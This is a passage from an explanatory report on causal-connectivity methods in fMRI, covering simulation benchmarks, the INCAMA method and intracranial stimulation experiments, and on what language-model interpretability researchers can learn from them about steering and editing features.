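Since nobody knows the true graph in a living human brain, researchers mostly test their methods on simulated data. Smith and colleagues ran the best-known test in *Network modelling methods for FMRI* (2011). They generated signals from dynamic causal modelling (DCM) equations with known connections, under 28 conditions with 50 simulated subjects each, and compared 38 estimation procedures. A typical simulated scan lasted ten minutes, with one image every three seconds. The neural delay between connected regions was about 50 milliseconds.

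Several methods, including partial correlation, regularised partial correlation and some Bayesian network methods, were good at finding which regions were connected. The direction of the connections was much harder to recover. Methods based on time lags did very poorly, and Smith and colleagues judged only one measure, Patel's τ, to be "reasonably successful". In *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series*, Sanchez-Romero, Ramsey and colleagues (2019) concluded from the same results that none of the methods was useful for finding direction.

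Lags failed in the simulation because the delay of the blood response varied between regions, with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. If the delays are independent and normally distributed, the difference between two regions' delays has a standard deviation of about 0.7 seconds, and a region whose neural activity leads by 0.05 seconds shows the earlier blood response only 53% of the time.

Later results are more encouraging. Ramsey, Hanson and Glymour (2011, *Multi-subject search correctly identifies causal connections and most causal directions*) searched for one graph across several simulated subjects and reported recovering most of the directions. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues joined ten scans into a series of 5,000 images and used the fact that the BOLD signal is not normally distributed, an asymmetry like the one LiNGAM exploits. Several methods then had a precision above 80%, so fewer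 than one in five of the arrows they drew were wrong. Two new methods also found more than 80% of the true arrows. However, these results come from the same simulator, and Sanchez-Romero and colleagues say its realism is open to question.

An experiment on epileptic rats supports their caution. Researchers recorded fMRI from three brain regions and used electrodes inside the brain to establish how activity spread. According to *Increasing robustness of pairwise methods for effective connectivity in magnetic resonance imaging*, Patel's τ, which had looked best in simulation, did no better than chance in a later analysis of these data. Granger causality, a lag-based method, and DCM both got the directions right for the group as a whole once the analysts had removed the estimated blood response from the signal. Three regions are too few to establish a general ranking, but the result shows that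 success on a simulator may not carry over to a brain.

#### A method from 2026

Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Causal Discovery from Indirect Neuroimaging Observations*, trained a neural network called INCAMA on simulated brains with known causal graphs. The network first estimates the neural activity behind the BOLD signal and then the delayed influences between 68 cortical regions. They applied it without further training to scans of 1,079 people performing a movement task. For these scans, they could only count how many of 12 well-established connections between visual and motor areas it found.

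| Method | F1 on simulated fMRI | Share of the 12 connections found in people | Share of its arrows that are among the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCAMA | 0.61 | 61% | 1.1% |
| Regression DCM (a faster, simplified DCM) | 0.26 | 14% | 0.2% |
| Granger causality after removing the blood response | 0.25 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Random arrows | | 14% | 0.2% |

The two older methods did no better than random arrows on the real scans, and INCAMA found more than four times as many of the known connections. The scores in the last column are very low mainly because the list of known connections is so short. INCAMA draws about 665 of the 4,556 possible arrows, and even a perfect method that drew that many would score only 1.8%. The short list also means the test can't show whether the roughly 658 arrows that aren't on it are right.

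INCAMA also has an advantage in the comparison on simulated data because it was trained on examples from a similar simulator. It still scores 0.58 without the step that removes the blood response, so most of its lead over the older methods comes from something other than that step, probably the training. Bae and colleagues describe the human results as a plausibility check and do not claim to have validated individual arrows.

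### Changing activity in a brain

The most common intervention in neuroimaging is a task. An experimenter can show a picture, play a sound or tell someone to move a finger, and each of these is an input u in a dynamic causal model (DCM). A contrasting prompt is the equivalent in a language model. Both affect many regions or features at once, so they show that the input matters without isolating the influence of any single region or feature.

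A brain lesion is closer to an ablation in a language model. If people with damage to a region lose an ability, that region or the fibres passing through it probably contributed to the ability. But researchers don't choose what a stroke damages, and it often affects several structures. The rest of the brain may also have had months to reorganise before the scan, and researchers seldom have a scan of the same person from before the injury.

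Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) is a reversible intervention in which a coil against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that induces a current in the cortex below. fMRI can record the response elsewhere in the brain. The coil also clicks and taps the scalp, so researchers need a control condition with the same sound and sensation. TMS mainly reaches the surface of the brain. *Causal Discovery for fMRI data* notes that non-invasive stimulation cannot directly change activity in the subthalamic nucleus, a deep structure that surgeons stimulate with implanted electrodes. Researchers might influence it through a region nearer the surface, but they would already need a causal graph to choose that region.

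#### Stimulating the auditory cortex

Doctors implant electrodes in the brains of some people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start. Researchers can pass a current through these electrodes during an fMRI scan. *Common fronto-temporal effective connectivity in humans and monkeys* used this method to compare the influence of the auditory cortex in people and macaques.

The researchers stimulated sites in the auditory cortex of both species and looked for responses in the lower side of the frontal lobe, which in humans includes areas important for speech, and in the inner part of the temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and supports memory. In the patients, they also used the implanted electrodes to measure how quickly a pulse in one region produced a response in another.

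*Mapping effective connectivity of human amygdala subdivisions with intracranial stimulation* describes a similar experiment on 16 patients at rest. Each burst had seven to nine electrical pulses at a rate of 100 per second, so it lasted less than a tenth of a second. The researchers repeated the stimulation over ten successive images, one every three seconds, and then left it off for 30 seconds. These long blocks give the slow BOLD signal time to rise and fall.

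Stimulating the auditory cortex changed activity in several frontal areas and in and around the hippocampus, in a very similar pattern in the two species. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates*, a review, reports that some of the monkey results match connections that anatomists had traced from neuron to neuron. The responses to stimulation are much better evidence of influence than a correlation, because the experimenters controlled when the activity began.

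A response near the hippocampus to electrical stimulation is evidence of a total effect, because the current may have arrived through any number of regions in between. The current can also excite fibres that merely pass near the electrode. Signals can travel backwards along a fibre, from its end to the cell it came from, so a response may reflect a connection that normally runs the other way. Response latencies help narrow down the routes. Researchers cannot freely choose the sites or the subjects, because surgeons decide where the electrodes go and the patients have epilepsy. *Failure to breathe persists without air hunger or alarm following amygdala seizures* mentions that younger patients may also need sedation in the scanner.

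In monkeys, researchers can follow a circuit by stimulating one region, finding a second region that responds, and then stimulating that one. But even if the first region influences the second and the second influences a third, stimulating the first may not affect the third. In the running example, the two routes from A to C cancel. To find such a cancellation in a brain, researchers would have to hold the middle region's activity constant while stimulating the first.

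### Point by point

| What the experimenter needs | In a language model | In fMRI, with stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| A reading of each unit | Every activation at every layer and token, at once and almost without noise | A delayed blood signal, averaged over large numbers of neurons |
| The same trial with one change | A replay of the same prompt | A new trial that starts from a different brain state |
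| A chosen value for one unit | Any feature at any value | A current that spreads to the surrounding tissue |
| A fixed value for the units in between | Any set of features, held at recorded values | No general means of doing it |
| The wiring | Every weight | Fibre tracts, in outline, and few of their strengths |
| One-way influence | Guaranteed within a forward pass | Uncommon, since most connected areas influence each other |

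The biggest practical difference is that researchers can replay a trial in a language model but not in a brain. Suppose stimulation raises a brain region's signal by 0.2%, while the signal varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1%. To estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, a researcher needs 800 trials with stimulation and 800 without. In a language model, one run with the intervention and one without give the exact effect on a given prompt, apart from rounding.

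The brain experiment also yields only an average effect, however many trials it has. If stimulation raised the signal by 1% on half the trials and lowered it by 1% on the rest, this average would be zero. The individual effects would be hard to recover because nobody can observe the same trial without the current. A researcher with a language model can list the effect for each prompt and then look for what the positive cases have in common.

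Feedback between regions makes even a clean brain experiment hard to interpret. Suppose regions 1 and 2 excite each other, each with a strength of 0.5. One extra unit of input to region 1 raises region 2, which raises region 1 again, and so on. Region 1 settles 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33 units higher and region 2 settles 0.67 units higher, although the direct effect of region 1 on region 2 is only 0.5. The extra 0.17 depends on the connection from region 2 back to region 1, which the experimenter may know nothing about. Within a language model's forward pass there are no such feedback connections, and a researcher can block any of the forward paths.

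Knowing a network's wiring is of limited help in understanding it. Researchers mapped the whole nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* in the 1980s, but Biswas and Shlizerman (2021) write in *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics* that it is still unclear what most of its connections do. Researchers with access to a language model's weights would be in much the same position if they could not also record and change its activity.

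### Problems that remain in a language model

Exact control over the network does not guarantee good variables. Smith and colleagues were most struck by how much inaccurate regions degraded the estimates in their simulations. Suppose two brain areas are unrelated, but each measured region mixes 80% of one area's signal with 20% of the other's. If the areas' signals have equal variance, the measured regions correlate at 0.32/0.68 = 0.47, and a graph would connect them. A dictionary can mix or divide concepts in the same way, and researchers have no anatomy to consult when two dictionaries disagree.

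The sparse autoencoder's dictionary is also incomplete, and its reconstruction error can produce apparent connections between features. Bae and colleagues warn of a similar problem in neuroimaging, where structures below the cortex, which INCAMA leaves out, may produce apparent connections between cortical regions. In a language model, however, a researcher can freeze or remove the reconstruction error.

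Changing one feature is also less precise than setting one number to a new value. The experimenter adds a direction to the activation vector, and other features may read from that direction too. The small dictionary at the start of the report had three encoder rows, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with biases of −3, −4 and −0.2. Starting from an activation vector of (0, 0), with ReLU features, the results of steering with the third feature's direction are:

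| Multiple of the direction added | Activation vector | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 10 | (6, 8) | 3 | 4 | 9.8 |

The weaker edit activates only the intended feature, while the stronger one activates all three. Similarly, a stronger electrical current spreads to more tissue. In a language model, however, a researcher can compute the spread before running the experiment and choose a strength that avoids it. That calculation covers only the features in the dictionary, and later layers may use the direction in ways that no feature describes.

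An exact edit can also put the network into a state that no text would produce, as several of the steering experiments described earlier suggest. Freezing can do the same. Holding B at 7 while setting A to 0 isolates A's direct effect on C, but if B is never above 3 when A is 0, the result describes the network's response to a combination that text never produces. Brain stimulation has this problem too, because a burst of pulses makes many neurons fire together in a way they otherwise might not. In a language model, researchers can search a large collection of text for prompts that nearly produce the edited combination, and give more weight to the results on those prompts.

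Finally, feedback returns through the text once the model writes more than one token, as in the symptom study by Lee and colleagues. Sampling also brings back some noise, since the same prompt can lead to different answers.

A researcher can separate an edit's influence through the text from its influence inside the network by running two experiments. In the first, the model processes the original answer word by word with the edit in place. The text is fixed, so any change in a later feature must come through the network's internal activations. In the second, the model generates freely after the edit, so the effect also includes whatever passes through the new text. The difference between the two results is the text's contribution, apart from chance variation in the sampled words. No comparable experiment exists for a conversation between two people, because a researcher cannot return either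 person to the state they were in before hearing a sentence.

### What to borrow from neuroimaging

The most useful habit is writing down the candidate models before looking at the results, which is the first item on the earlier checklist. DCM requires this because researchers must specify each model to compute its evidence. In feature-graph studies, researchers often search thousands of features first and interpret the strongest arrows afterwards, which makes it easy to find a plausible explanation for almost any result.

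The dispute over DCM is a reason to also check how well the graphs in that comparison fit, since the best of several graphs may still predict the activations badly. Some comparisons can still be useful when the fit is poor, as Protzner and McIntosh's simulations showed for differences between tasks.

Language model researchers can also adopt neuroimaging's practice of testing methods on simulated data. A small transformer with a known circuit can show whether a method works at all, but the ranking of methods may change on a real language model. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison on a real model, checking each method's estimated graph against the measured effects of interventions.

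Neuroimagers accept plausibility as evidence for an estimated graph because they often have nothing better. If the graph connects visual areas to motor areas during a movement task, that counts in its favour. Researchers who study language model features have less reason to rely on plausibility alone. An arrow from a feature for plural nouns to one for plural verbs also looks plausible, but they can test it, often quickly, by editing the first feature and measuring the second.

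Language model researchers also do not need many of the methods that neuroimagers developed to deal with the limits of their instruments. Estimating a feature graph requires no model of blood flow, and within a forward pass it requires no inference from time lags, because the order of the layers is known. Researchers can therefore put more effort into the problems that exact recordings do not solve, especially whether the features are the right variables and whether an edit resembles anything the network does on its own.
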